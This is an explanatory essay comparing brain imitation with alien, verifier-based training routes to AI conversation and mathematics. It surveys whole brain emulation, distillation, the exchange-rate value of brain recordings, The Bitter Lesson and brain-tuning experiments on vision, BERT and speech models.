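# Imitating the Brain or Building Something Alien: Which Route Leads First to Conversation, and Which to Mathematics?

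## What are the two routes, and what counts as success?

Alan Turing, a British mathematician and a founder of computer science, ended *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the paper that gave artificial intelligence (AI) its best-known test, by asking which human skill machines should take up first. He hoped that machines would in time compete with people in every purely intellectual field. Many people, he wrote, favoured starting with a very abstract activity such as chess. One could also argue for giving a machine good sense organs and teaching it to understand and speak English as one teaches a child, by pointing at things and naming them. He did not know which was right and thought that researchers should try both.

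Researchers tried both, and Turing's question about where to start has since become a dispute about method. Some people expect human-level skill to come first from brain imitation, which means training an AI to reproduce human brain activity or human behaviour. Others expect it from non-brain-like routes, which rely on search, formal checking or a machine's own practice instead of human examples. A common view is that imitation will produce machines that people can talk to, while non-brain-like methods will produce superhuman skill in narrow fields such as mathematics.

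To test that answer, we need to separate two things "brain-like" can describe, how a system is built and what it learns from. Turing already distinguished them. He wanted to teach a machine somewhat as one teaches a child, but he thought it unimportant that computers and nervous systems both use electricity. Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, designed in the nineteenth century but never finished, would have run on wheels and cards, yet Turing considered it in a sense equivalent to any electronic computer.

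### How a system is built

Nearly all the systems in this dispute are artificial neural networks, which are mathematical functions with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. A network's units are arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the products, applies a simple function to the sum and passes the result to the next layer.

Artificial neural networks began as a simplified model of the brain. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* traces them to 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described the nerve cell as a device that is either on or off. In 1958 Frank Rosenblatt publicised the perceptron, a machine that adjusted its weights depending on whether its predictions were accurate. The resemblance does not go much further. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons of many different kinds and some 100 trillion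 connections, along with chemical messengers that alter the behaviour of whole regions over seconds or minutes. A modern artificial network needs between five and eight layers of units to match the complexity of one biological neuron. The usual training method, backpropagation, calculates how much each weight contributed to an error, and its inventors did not take it directly from neuroscience. Networks that recognise objects in pictures do borrow from biology, however, using a simplified version of the layered visual system that David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found in cats.

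A system can resemble the brain's structure more or less closely. The extreme case is whole brain emulation, a computer simulation of a particular brain that is detailed enough to behave as that brain would. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, describe the basic idea as scanning a brain's structure in detail and building a software model from the scan. They suppose that a complete record of the brain's parts, plus the local rules by which those parts change from moment to moment, should be enough, even if nobody understands how the brain produces intelligence.

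Their definition also gives a precise way to say what imitation leaves out. Suppose a system has an internal state x(t), receives inputs I and produces outputs O(t), where

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and O(t) = g(x(t)).

A second system *simulates* the first if, starting from a matching state, it gives the same outputs for the same inputs, within some tolerance. It *emulates* the first only if its internal rule is also f, apart from a relabelling of the states. Sandberg and Bostrom add that no copy of a chaotic system could meet the strict definition for long, and that the brain is probably chaotic. They therefore suggest requiring only that the copy's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. A machine that learns to talk from human writing is trained to reproduce O, but its training does not require it to arrive at f.

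### What a system learns from

Training a network means making many small changes to its weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are.

Language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, offer the simplest example. A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of its training, the text comes from human writers, and the loss at each step is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word the writer used. The loss is about 0.69 if that probability was one half and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. Lowering the average loss over an enormous body of text means predicting more accurately what a person would have written.

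Pretraining is therefore a form of imitation learning, which trains a model to produce what a human would have produced in the same situation. The same loss can train a network on the games of expert Go players, with the expert's next move in place of the writer's next word. Both models learn from behavioural data, which are records of what people do, including what they write and say, which moves they play and which answers they prefer.

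In reinforcement learning, the system has no example to copy. It tries something, receives a reward or a penalty, and training makes rewarded behaviour more likely. Turing described a "child machine" that worked on this principle, and he had already taught one such machine a few things. He also saw that the method is weak because each reward carries very little information. A child who had to discover the words of a poem by guessing, and was hit for every wrong guess, would be hit many times. Turing concluded that a teacher also needs a way to give plain instructions.

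Reinforcement learning has the advantage that nobody needs to know the right answer beforehand, as long as there is a way to recognise it. Turing called learning a search for behaviour that will satisfy "the teacher (or some other criterion)", and the two routes differ in which of these judges the behaviour. When a human teacher gives the reward, the system learns what people approve of. Chatbot developers do this on a large scale by having people rate a model's answers and using the ratings as the reward. Although this training uses reinforcement, its signal is still human behaviour.

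A verifier is a program that decides whether an answer is correct without relying on a person's judgment. In mathematics it can be a proof checker, which accepts a proof written in a formal language only if every step follows from the rules of logic. In a board game the rules serve this purpose by determining who has won. Games also allow self-play, in which a system practises against copies of itself. The opponent improves at the same rate as the learner, so the practice does not become too easy, and the supply of new games is limited only by computing time. AlphaGo Zero, a program that the company DeepMind presented in 2017, learned Go this way without studying any human games.

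The remaining kind of training signal is neural data, meaning recordings of brain activity. Donoso (2026), in *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, uses a convenient notation to distinguish it from behavioural data. B(t) is everything a person's brain does over time, and A(t) is the person's observable actions. All voluntary actions start in the brain, so A(t) is a kind of projection of B(t) that leaves much of it out. A recording, B\*(t), is an imperfect approximation of B(t). Donoso hypothesises that B\*(t) holds information about how people perceive, value and reason that never appears in A(t), and that a model could learn from it. He accepts that recording brains merely to recover text would make little sense, because text is already plentiful and easy to get. His paper is theoretical, and he works for a neurotechnology firm, so it is better evidence of what supporters hope for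 than of what the method can do.

Learning from brain recordings is related to distillation, in which engineers train one network to match the outputs or internal activity of another, called the teacher, rather than only the right answers. The essay *WBE and DRL*, which credits the idea to an online commentator called starspawn0, proposes that a human brain could replace the teacher network. Researchers would show a set of pictures to many people, record their brains, and adjust a network until its internal activity resembled the recordings. The aim would be to capture what brains have in common rather than to copy any one person. The essay places this between learning from scratch and whole brain emulation, and describes it as highly marginal compared with the standard method of using larger models and more data. Brain-tuning means taking a model that already works and training it further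 so that its internal activity predicts recorded brain activity.

### What brain recordings measure

How much a model could learn from neural data depends on what the instruments pick up, and every one of them gives something away.

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks brain activity indirectly, by measuring the balance of oxygenated and deoxygenated blood, which shifts when nearby neurons are active. *Recent advances in functional neuroimaging analysis for cognitive neuroscience* puts its spatial precision at a few millimetres across the whole brain. Its timing is poor, and the person has to lie still inside a large, expensive scanner.

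Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. It tracks changes from one millisecond to the next, costs little and works with wearable devices, but the signal spreads out as it passes through the head. *Shape-changing electrode array for minimally invasive large-scale intracranial brain activity mapping* gives EEG's spatial resolution as centimetres. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) records the magnetic fields that this activity produces. It is as fast as EEG and locates the activity more precisely, but costs much more.

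Implanted electrodes measure both the timing and the location of brain activity well, but they require surgery. Researchers usually work with epilepsy patients whose doctors have implanted electrodes to find the source of their seizures. According to *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within*, a 2026 review, the electrodes may lie on the surface of the cortex or reach deep into the brain, and each typically picks up the combined activity of many neurons in a few cubic millimetres of tissue. Very fine wires can record single cells. The main limitation is coverage. According to *A Gaussian Process Model of Human Electrocorticographic Data*, safety limits how many electrodes one patient can have, and their placement depends on medical need.

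Brain recordings are also noisy, and brains differ from person to person. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) recommends trying to fine-tune language models on existing fMRI data, and advises researchers making new recordings to collect ten hours or more from each person to reduce the effect of noise. A pretraining corpus, by comparison, consists of text that people have already written for other reasons. Some large models focus on brain recordings, and *A Roadmap for MEG Foundation Models* (2026) describes such work for MEG, EEG, fMRI and implanted electrodes. These models are mostly tools for neuroscience, and predicting brain signals well does not by itself enable a model to talk or prove theorems.

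### Where the systems fall

With build and learning signal separated, the main candidates fall into place as follows.

| Build | Neural data | Behavioural data | Own practice with a verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-like | Whole brain emulation | No leading system | No leading system |
| Not brain-like | Brain-tuned model | Language model | Self-taught Go player; theorem prover |

Whole brain emulation fits its cell only loosely, because it would rely mainly on a scan of the brain's structure, whereas "neural data" usually means recordings of activity. The finished emulation also would not need to be trained. The other two cells in the top row are not quite empty. Some researchers build networks with features of real neurons, such as units that fire at different rates, and such a network could learn from any of the three signals. None of the leading systems in conversation or mathematics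 works this way.

The bottom row holds nearly everything that has mattered so far, but the language model is hard to classify. Its design is alien, since it does arithmetic on pieces of words, learns by backpropagation, and sees far more text in training than anybody could read in a lifetime. Thomas Naselaris, a neuroscientist interviewed by Quanta Magazine, regards such systems as new routes to intelligence rather than re-creations of human biology. Yet pretraining rewards the model only for predicting human text. Donoso even suggests that one could, with some caution, view these models as predictors of how a human brain would answer a request, although the human is an idealised one with vast knowledge and a helpful manner.

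As a result, both sides can claim a language model's success. People who expected imitation to win can point to its training data, and those who expected alien machines to win can point to its network. Neither claim means much until the person making it says whether "imitation" refers to brain activity or behaviour. The success of a system that learned from text is no evidence that brain recordings were needed, so the two forms of imitation need to be judged separately.

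Many current systems also fit in more than one cell. A developer may pretrain a language model on human text and then have it practise on mathematical problems with a verifier. Many recent theorem provers began this way, as did many of the chatbots that now work through problems step by step. For such hybrids, the useful question is how much of the skill came from each stage.

### Six thresholds

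"Conversation" and "mathematics" each cover a wide range of difficulty, so which came first depends on the levels we compare. Three levels of each are enough for most purposes.

The lowest level for conversation comes from Turing's paper. In his imitation game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room. The interrogator tries to work out which is the woman, and the man tries to cause a mistake. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. In the later standard version, usually called the Turing test, the interrogator questions one machine and one person and has to say which is which.

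Turing also predicted that in about fifty years, by the end of the century, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. The remaining 30 per cent was part of that prediction, though people sometimes treat it as the pass mark. The game sets a stricter standard, because it compares the interrogator's errors with those made in a game between two humans. In the standard version, the machine meets the equivalent standard if the interrogator does no better than a coin toss.

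*Passing for human in a short test* means that ordinary interrogators cannot reliably pick out the machine after about five minutes of typed conversation. *Holding up over long acquaintance* means that someone who talks with the machine for weeks or months, and is free to probe it, still finds it as coherent as a human acquaintance. The machine would have to remember their conversations, keep its account of itself consistent and respond sensibly as the person's life changed. *Outdoing skilled people at a social task* means getting better results than competent professionals at work such as persuading, negotiating, teaching or counselling. The measure is the outcome, such as whether the pupil learned or the donor gave, so the machine does not need to pass for human.

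Unlike all the other thresholds, the short test rewards resemblance to a person over ability. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764 and, after about thirty seconds, gets the answer 105,621. The correct answer is 105,721. A machine that gave the right total at once would have been easy to identify as a machine. Turing acknowledged a related objection, which he called very strong, that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does. He replied that this need not trouble anyone if a machine could play the game well anyway. His reply defends treating a pass as evidence of ability, but a failure may show only that the machine is unlike a person.

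In mathematics, *Olympiad gold* means a score at the gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, the yearly contest for secondary-school students. Contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours to solve six problems, and about one in twelve wins gold. The problems are new to the contestants and require ingenuity, but the setters already have solutions and know that a gifted teenager could solve each one. *New research results* means proving something that nobody had proved before and that mathematicians consider worth knowing, with the machine supplying the decisive ideas. *Work beyond the best mathematicians* means doing so regularly, across many branches of mathematics, on problems that the leading specialists have failed to solve. In its fullest form, this would include choosing which questions to ask and building the theories that answer them.

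A proof checker can confirm that a proof is valid at any of these levels, but not that the theorem is interesting, so the two higher thresholds in mathematics still depend partly on human judgement.

No common scale measures success in both conversation and mathematics, so we can't tell whether winning an Olympiad medal is harder than keeping a person's trust for a month. Someone who compares the five-minute test with work beyond the best mathematicians is likely to find that conversation came first, but the same history could put mathematics first if they compare Olympiad gold with long acquaintance.

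## Why would one route lead to conversation and the other to mathematics?

The common view includes only the strongest part of the argument for each route, but the main advocates of both routes claim more. Supporters of brain imitation hope it will lead to general intelligence, including reasoning. The best-known critics of imitation expect machines that learn from their own experience to become superhuman, and not only in mathematics.

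### The case for imitation

The argument has four premises.

1. A person who can do a task has a working solution to it in their brain.
2. The person's behaviour reveals part of that solution, and a recording of their brain reveals more.
3. A learner that sees more of its teacher's workings needs fewer examples.
4. In conversation people set the standard, and nobody can write that standard down as a rule, so a machine has to learn it from people.

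The point about conversation is enough to favour learning from human behaviour. Anyone who wants to add brain recordings also has to show that they reveal more than behaviour does, and that a learner can use the extra information.

The online commentator starspawn0 argued for using brain recordings in a Reddit post, "A possible unexpected path to strong AI (AGI)". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a machine with roughly human ability in every area. The writer Gwern Branwen took up the idea in *WBE and DRL*, which his *‘brain imitation learning’ directory* dates to 2018. Branwen compares brain imitation mainly with whole brain emulation. An emulation would need a scan of a brain and enough computing power to run the result, while a network that learns to imitate brains could avoid much of that work and might reach AGI much sooner. He does not claim that brain imitation would master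 conversation first. He was surprised that the early experiments worked at all, since he would have expected scalp recordings to contain nothing about music or pictures that a network could not learn more easily by itself.

In one of his examples, a network can learn to predict where people look while driving, and so learn what matters in a scene. In another, if two pictures produce similar brain activity, a training program can treat them as similar in meaning and penalise a network that places them far apart. In both cases, the recordings supplement the usual training data.

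*Large Language Models Suggest a Path to Ems*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a reason to expect imitation to be fast ("ems" are emulated people). It ranks three ways of acquiring intelligence by difficulty. The hardest is learning from scratch by reinforcement in a simulated world, as AlphaGo Zero learned Go. Such a system must discover both how its world works and how to act in it, and rewards are so rare that it struggles to tell which of its many earlier actions earned them. Imitating people is easier because human data contains both a picture of the world and examples of what to do in it. Language models learn this way and, in the author's view, so do children. The easiest is distillation, because the student system can inspect its teacher's internals.

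The author admits that this explanation of language models' success came after the fact. He or she also concedes that reinforcement learning does well in narrow domains where self-play can generate the training data, such as chess and Go. If mathematics is counted among those domains, this concession is close to the common view.

### How distillation works, and whether a brain can be the teacher

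In ordinary distillation, the network in training, called the student, is usually smaller than its teacher and takes less compute to run. Engineers give both the same input and adjust the student's weights to bring its output closer to the teacher's, while the teacher's weights stay fixed.

The student learns more from each example than it would in ordinary training. If the task is to sort pictures into 1,000 classes, a human label identifies one class, so it carries at most log₂ 1,000 bits, or about 10. (Ten yes-or-no questions are enough to pick out one item among 1,024.) The teacher network gives 1,000 probabilities, one for each class, and 999 of them can vary freely because they must all add up to one.

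A small case shows what the extra numbers do. For a picture of a husky, let the teacher give 0.90 to "husky", 0.09 to "malamute", which is a similar breed, and 0.01 to "teapot". One student gives the same three values. Another gives 0.90 to "husky", 0.01 to "malamute" and 0.09 to "teapot". If the only training signal is the label "husky", both students have a loss of −ln 0.90, or about 0.11, and nothing corrects the one that confuses dogs with crockery. Measured against the teacher's whole distribution, the loss is

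−Σ pᵢ ln qᵢ,

where pᵢ is the teacher's probability for class i and qᵢ is the student's. The first student now has a loss of about 0.36 and the second about 0.53. A single picture of a husky has taught the student something about malamutes and teapots.

Engineers can also train the student to match the teacher's internal activity. They record the values in one of the teacher's layers, h_T, and one of the student's, h_S, and add a term such as λ‖W·h_S − h_T‖² to the loss. W is a learned table of weights that translates between layers of different sizes, and λ sets how much the match counts. A layer may hold thousands of values for each input. Many of them will be redundant or irrelevant to the task, but together they give the student a far more detailed target than a label does.

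The analogy with distillation weakens when the teacher is a human brain, as it is in the imitation argument. The LessWrong post lists two things that distillation normally requires: perfect information about at least some parts of the teacher, and the freedom to do calculations on its internal states and weights. Nobody has either for a living brain. According to the post, 100,000 implanted fibres per person would probably be too many to ask for, and EEG caps would reveal so little that the money would be better spent on hiring more people without caps. Electrodes that barely penetrate the brain might be a reasonable compromise.

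Researchers could test part of this without brain data. The author suggests taking an artificial teacher, hiding most of its internal state, adding noise to the rest, and checking whether a student still learns faster than from the teacher's answers alone. Another forum post, *What are the mostly likely ways AGI will emerge*, proposes supplementing a language model with fMRI data from as many people as possible, and also recommends using artificial networks to study what is lost when an observer sees only groups of neurons. If distillation failed under these conditions with a teacher whose every weight can be inspected, there would be little reason to expect it to work with people.

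### How much a recording could be worth

When someone chooses the next word of a sentence, the text preserves only the choice. Donoso describes what a brain recording might add. Activity in the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain that responds to reward, could show how rewarding the person expected the word to be. Activity in the frontopolar cortex, at the front of the brain, could show how strong the alternatives were, and activity in regions involved in thinking about other people could reveal social reasons for the choice. In the earlier example, the recording might show that "malamute" was a close second.

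However, a language model already gets some of this from the volume of its training text. If thousands of people continue similar sentences in different ways, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the proportion of people who choose each continuation, so the model learns a full distribution from many single choices. For common situations, recordings would have to supply something else, such as the reasons behind a choice.

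Lewis, Schwab and Pitkow (2026), in *How Much is Brain Data Worth for Machine Learning?*, turn the question into an exchange rate. Let ε(n_B, n_T) be the error of a model trained on n_B brain samples and n_T ordinary examples of the task. The exchange rate ρ is the number that satisfies

ε(n_B, n_T) = ε(0, n_T + ρ·n_B).

If ρ is 2, each brain sample is as useful as two ordinary examples. To calculate ρ, Lewis and colleagues use a deliberately simple model in which the brain, the recording device and the task all respond linearly to the input, with random noise. The recorded part of the brain responds to only some features of the input. The misalignment, m, measures how much the task depends on the other features.

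In this model the exchange rate falls as recordings accumulate. When both kinds of data are plentiful, the total value of the recordings, measured in ordinary examples, levels off at

σ²(d − k)² / (d·m²),

where d is the number of input features, k is the number of independent features the recordings capture, and σ² is the noise in the task's answers. Take 1,000 features, of which the recordings capture 100, a noise of 1 and a misalignment of 0.05. Then even an unlimited supply of recordings is worth only 324,000 ordinary examples. If the misalignment is ten times larger, the value falls to 3,240. For a developer with 300,000 examples, the better-aligned recordings would be a large gain, but one who already had a billion would save about 0.03 per cent.

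Lewis and colleagues also found that brain recordings help by showing the learner which features of the input it can safely ignore, namely those the recorded activity does not respond to. For features the activity does respond to, the recordings add nothing once there is enough ordinary data.

Real brains and language models are far from linear, so these numbers should not be read as a forecast. The model does show that the imitation argument depends on two conditions, because recordings help most when the brain attends to what the task needs and ordinary examples are scarce. Conversation may well meet the first condition, since the human standard comes from brains, but it hardly meets the second, because people have written an enormous amount of text. Donoso makes a similar distinction when he considers the proposition that brain data is useful only if it becomes cheaper than behavioural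 data or reveals information that behaviour cannot.

### Why people might be needed for conversation

A proof checker can reject an invalid proof, but no program can decide in general whether a joke was well judged, an apology was sincere or advice came at the right moment. The people in the conversation decide, often without being able to explain how. Branwen suggests using brain activity as the reward in such cases, and mentions moral judgments and feelings of safety or fairness.

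But people can apply a standard they cannot explain. A rater with no theory of tact can say which of two replies is more tactful, and chatbot developers already train on such judgments. The lack of a written rule is therefore a good reason to use some kind of human data, but a much weaker reason to use recordings.

Donoso tries to close this gap with a method he calls reinforcement learning from human brain. It adds one term to the objective developers already use when they train on ratings:

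J = E[ r(x, y) + α·B(x, y) − β·log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ].

Here x is a request and y is the model's answer. The reward r(x, y) comes from a second model that predicts how people would rate the answer. The last term discourages the model, π, from drifting too far from its earlier version, π_ref. The new term, B(x, y), is a number taken from a person's brain activity as they read the answer, measured in regions that respond to value, and α sets its weight. When α is zero, this is ordinary training on ratings. Developers would not have to scan someone for every answer, because another model could learn to predict B.

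This approach is attractive because a rating compresses a complicated reaction into a single verdict, while the brain may register confidence, effort or surprise separately and without any decision to report them. The lack of a decision is also a weakness, because an immediate pleasant reaction to flattery might raise B even if the reader, on reflection, would prefer to be corrected. Another difficulty, which Donoso acknowledges, is that activity in a brain region does not straightforwardly reveal which mental process caused it.

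Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, give a fuller account of what text might leave out. They use "cognitive dark matter" for brain functions that shape behaviour but are hard to infer from it. These include social reasoning, emotional intelligence, and the abilities to monitor one's own thinking and to keep learning throughout life. Some of these functions operate privately, while others are visible mostly when people are together in settings that leave few traces on the internet. Besides brain recordings, Mineault and colleagues propose tracking people's eyes, asking them to think aloud as they work, and using psychological models to infer hidden steps from behaviour.

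Their evidence narrows the claim about conversation. They adapt an existing classification of AI abilities that puts understanding and producing language in the top group, where machines already do well. Social reasoning, empathy and emotional intelligence fall in the lowest group, labelled "rarely explored". If this is right, a machine needs no help from neuroscience to pass for human in a five-minute test. Recordings would matter, if at all, for long acquaintance or for outdoing skilled people at social tasks. But "rarely explored" describes how much work researchers have done, so it does not prove that text and ratings cannot teach these skills.

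Supporters of brain data do not concede mathematics either. Donoso's second proposal, chain of thought from human brain, would use signals from the prefrontal cortex to guide a model to try another line of reasoning when the current one looks unreliable. One obstacle he sees is that hard problems can occupy a person for hours or days, while a recording session is much shorter, and lessons from short puzzles may not carry over. He also leaves open whether human reasoning is close to the most efficient kind available, while people who favour alien methods for mathematics think it is not.

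### The case for alien methods

Their argument can also be written as four premises.

1. Human brains did not evolve to do mathematics, so a copy of one inherits a design made for other purposes.
2. A machine can check a proof, so a learner can get a correct reward without asking anybody.
3. Imitation tends to stop at the level of the teacher.
4. In the long run, methods that improve with more computation overtake methods that depend on what people supply.

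The argument from evolution is the weakest. Written mathematics is only a few thousand years old, too recent for evolution to have shaped a brain around it, and human working memory is small. The argument is related to Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks hard for people are often easy for machines. It makes it likely that a better design than the brain for mathematics exists, but we can't infer from it how soon anybody will find one. The objects mathematicians study, and their sense of which theorems are worth proving, also came from human brains.

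Automatic checking matters more. A proof checker gives consistent verdicts and can judge as many attempts as the developer can run, but it can only reward proofs that the learner finds. If a proof needs 15 correct steps in a row and each step offers 20 choices, there are about 3 × 10¹⁹ possible sequences. If only one works, a learner that guesses at random will practically never earn a reward. It has to begin with easier problems or get its first good guesses from somewhere else, most obviously from human mathematics. The LessWrong author ranks learning from scratch as the hardest method because of this same shortage of rewards.

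The training loss limits imitation because it is lowest when the model gives each answer as often as people do. If 70 per cent of people solve a problem correctly and 30 per cent make the same mistake, the model will be right 70 per cent of the time. Its developer can do better by always taking the model's most probable answer, which in this case is always right. A model can also combine knowledge that no single person has. So imitation may well produce a model that is better than the average person, or even one that is better across many subjects than any one person. But imitation is harder to rely on for problems that most people get wrong or nobody has solved, because the most common human answer is wrong or the data contains no answer. In mathematics, imitation therefore seems less likely to produce new research results than to win Olympiad gold.

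The claim about computation comes from *The Bitter Lesson*, by Richard Sutton (2019), a leading researcher in reinforcement learning. Sutton argues that researchers have repeatedly tried to build their own understanding of a subject into a program. This helps at first, but progress levels off, and a more general method that uses far more computation eventually overtakes it. The program that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. Go followed the same pattern some twenty years later, with learning by self-play added. Speech recognition moved from knowledge of words and the vocal tract to statistics and then to deep learning, and computer vision changed similarly. Sutton concludes that search and learning are the two methods that seem to keep improving however much computation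 becomes available.

This essay criticizes knowledge that researchers write into a program by hand, which is different from training on human data, though people often cite it against imitation. One of Sutton's own success stories, modern speech recognition, depends on huge training sets. A language model is a general method that learns from large amounts of data and computation, so it could confirm the lesson. However, Sutton's ending does support the case against imitation, since he wants "agents that can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered."

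Brain imitation fits Sutton's essay just as awkwardly. Training on brain recordings does not require understanding how the brain works, so the method avoids the mistake he describes. But the supply of recordings is limited. Doubling the computing power lets a theorem prover attempt roughly twice as many proofs, but it does not double the hours that volunteers will spend in a scanner.

Sutton and David Silver, who had helped to create AlphaGo at DeepMind, later criticized the reliance on human data directly in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). According to TechTalks' *Are we at the cusp of a new era for artificial intelligence?* (2025), they argue that progress driven only by supervised learning from human data is slowing. TechRepublic's *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?* describes how they divide the field's history into three eras. In the era of simulation, systems such as AlphaGo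 learned in games. GPT-3, an early large language model, opened the era of human data. The era of experience began in 2024 with AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad after reinforcement learning with a formal proof system.

Their best example is therefore mathematical, but their claim is general. They expect the data that systems generate by acting in the world to far exceed the human data in use today, according to VentureBeat's *The era of experience will unleash self-learning AI agents across the web*. They want agents that learn over long periods and are rewarded for the consequences of their actions, whereas current systems are often rewarded according to someone's prior judgment of their answers.

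Applied to conversation, this would challenge the idea that a machine must copy people to learn social skills. A tutoring system could be rewarded for pupils' later exam results, and might discover ways of teaching that no human teacher uses. But it would still need pupils, who take weeks to learn algebra, whereas a Go program can play against itself as fast as its hardware allows. A developer could simulate the pupils, but the simulations would need to behave like real pupils, and the obvious way to achieve that is to train them on human data. The best reason for thinking that conversation and mathematics differ is that a machine can practise quickly in a field with a verifier, while social practice either runs at human speed or relies on an imitation of people.

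### What evidence could settle

Four of the claims in these arguments are open to testing.

The first claim is *that recordings add something text lacks*. A fair test would train two copies of a model on the same ordinary data and give only one of them the recordings. A third copy should get recordings unrelated to the task, because Lewis and colleagues calculate that even completely misaligned brain data can produce a small benefit by keeping the model from fitting noise. Brain-tuning experiments are directly relevant to this claim.

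It also matters *whether enough recordings can be collected*. Donoso does not assume that existing datasets are large enough. Mineault and colleagues found that the large ones mostly cover vision and language, which machines already handle well, and that nobody has built comparable datasets for the social abilities the researchers care about. Companies report that collection is speeding up. According to Tom's Hardware's *Basement AI lab captures 10,000 hours of brain scans*, the start-up Conduit says it gathered about 10,000 hours of non-invasive recordings from thousands of people in six months. But Conduit collected them to turn thoughts into text, not to teach a model to reason or get along with people.

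The claim that social skill needs human data would fail if a system learned to converse or persuade without human text, human ratings or simulated people built from such data. If a model instead began with human text and then improved far beyond skilled people by practising for outcomes, imitation would have been necessary at the start but not enough to reach the highest threshold.

The corresponding claim about mathematics is that an AI can learn it without human data. The clearest support would be a prover that started with only the rules of logic and reached Olympiad gold or proved new theorems that mathematicians care about. If the prover had first read human mathematics, its success would be harder to interpret.

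## What has training on brain recordings achieved?

Researchers have used brain recordings to train image classifiers, speech models and small language models, and many of these models improved at simple tasks. There is much less evidence that the models learned anything from the recordings that they could not have learned from cheaper data. In the best-controlled experiment, brain recordings improved a speech model, whereas extra audio did not. But on the two tasks where the recordings helped most, training the same model on the internal activity of a text-based language model worked slightly better.

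### How the training works

The usual objective has two parts:

L = L_task + λ·‖W·h(x) − b(x)‖².

Here x is an input such as a sentence. L_task is the loss for the model's original task, such as predicting the next word, and it keeps the model from losing that ability as it adapts to the recordings. The second term is the one engineers use in distillation to match a teacher network's internal activity, but with a person as the teacher. W now turns the model's activity, h(x), into a prediction of b(x), the recorded brain activity of someone who read or heard x, and λ again sets how much the error counts.

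Training adjusts both W and the network. If researchers froze the network and fitted only W, they would measure how well the network already matched the brain, but the network would learn nothing. After training, they can discard W, and the network needs no more brain data.

With fMRI, researchers also have to allow for a delay. Blood flow peaks roughly six seconds after a person sees or hears something, and the scanner takes an image only about every two seconds, so each image reflects several words. The model therefore predicts each image from the stretch of text or sound that came before it.

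Some experiments use the brain term without the task term. Others use the recordings without trying to predict them. According to *Distilling Neural Population Geometry into Transformers and GRUs for Motor Control* (2026), brain activity can also determine how much each training example counts, provide a pattern for the model's internal activity to match, or act as feedback on the model's behaviour.

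Researchers can check whether a gain comes from the recordings by comparing the model with a copy trained only on the same text or audio, and with another trained on shuffled recordings, where each sentence is paired with the brain's response to a different sentence. A harder test is to compare it with a copy trained on the activity of another artificial network instead of a brain, which costs far less to collect.

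### Early experiments with pictures and text

In *Using Human Brain Activity to Guide Machine Learning*, Fong, Scheirer and Cox (2017) used fMRI recordings to decide how heavily to penalise a classifier's mistakes. The recordings came from one adult who had looked at 1,386 photographs.

The classifier was a support vector machine, which learns a boundary between two groups, such as pictures with and without animals. Its ordinary loss is max(0, 1 − z), where z is positive for a correct answer and grows with the classifier's confidence. Fong and colleagues multiplied this loss by 1 + c. They got c from a separate classifier, trained to estimate from brain activity alone the probability that the person was looking at an animal. If the main classifier misses an animal with z = −0.5, the ordinary loss is 1.5. If the person's brain activity clearly indicated an animal, with c = 0.8, the loss rises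 to 2.7. Training therefore penalises mistakes most heavily on pictures that a person recognises easily.

The weights improved accuracy for all four categories the researchers tested: people, animals, buildings and food. A brain area that responds to bodies was especially useful for recognising people and animals, and one that responds to places was useful for buildings, roughly as neuroscientists would expect. This makes it less likely that any uneven weights would have worked as well.

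However, the comparison classifier was trained on the same photographs without the weights, so we cannot tell from the experiment how many extra labelled photographs would have produced the same gain. The improvement was much larger when the classifier used simple, hand-designed descriptions of the pictures than when it used features from a trained neural network. Fong and colleagues suggested that the network's features might already contain some of the information in the brain data.

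*Brainformer* (2023) added a loss that guides a vision model with fMRI signals, and found the results competitive with those of a leading method that transfers knowledge from text. That is a respectable result for brain data, but text is much easier to get.

In *Inducing brain-relevant bias in natural language processing models*, Schwartz, Toneva and Wehbe (2019) applied the idea to BERT, a language model that learns by filling in missing words. They used recordings of people reading a 5,176-word chapter of a Harry Potter novel, with each word shown for half a second. Nine people read it in an fMRI scanner, and eight provided usable MEG recordings. Training on these data made BERT better at predicting brain activity. A model trained on one reader also predicted other readers' activity better than the original BERT did, so it had learned something that their brains shared.

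The effect on language skills was small. Schwartz and colleagues tested two versions of BERT trained on brain recordings on GLUE, a standard collection of language tests. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the original BERT scored 61.0 and the new versions 65.4 and 62.0. On a test of whether a passage answers a question, the original scored 89.0 and the new versions 91.7 and 91.5. Most other scores changed by less than one point, and some fell. Schwartz and colleagues compared the new versions with BERT's published scores, not with a copy trained on the same chapter without brain data. They claimed only that the training did no harm and might have helped.

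### Speech models

Stronger evidence came from *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning* (Moussa, Klakow and Toneva, 2024). The researchers used three families of speech models, Wav2vec2.0, HuBERT and the listening half of Whisper, in versions with about 90 million weights. The recordings came from eight people who each heard 6.4 hours of stories from the podcast The Moth Radio Hour in an fMRI scanner. Because the usable recording sites differed between people, the researchers trained a separate copy of each model for each person. They left out the task term and trained the models only to predict the recordings.

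Brain-tuning improved how well Wav2vec2.0 and HuBERT matched new recordings from the brain's language regions by about 30 per cent. Whisper did not improve significantly on this measure. All three families did better on most practical tasks, including recognising which of 35 commands someone had spoken and which of 46 actions a request called for. The exception was recognising emotion, where one family improved slightly and two got slightly worse.

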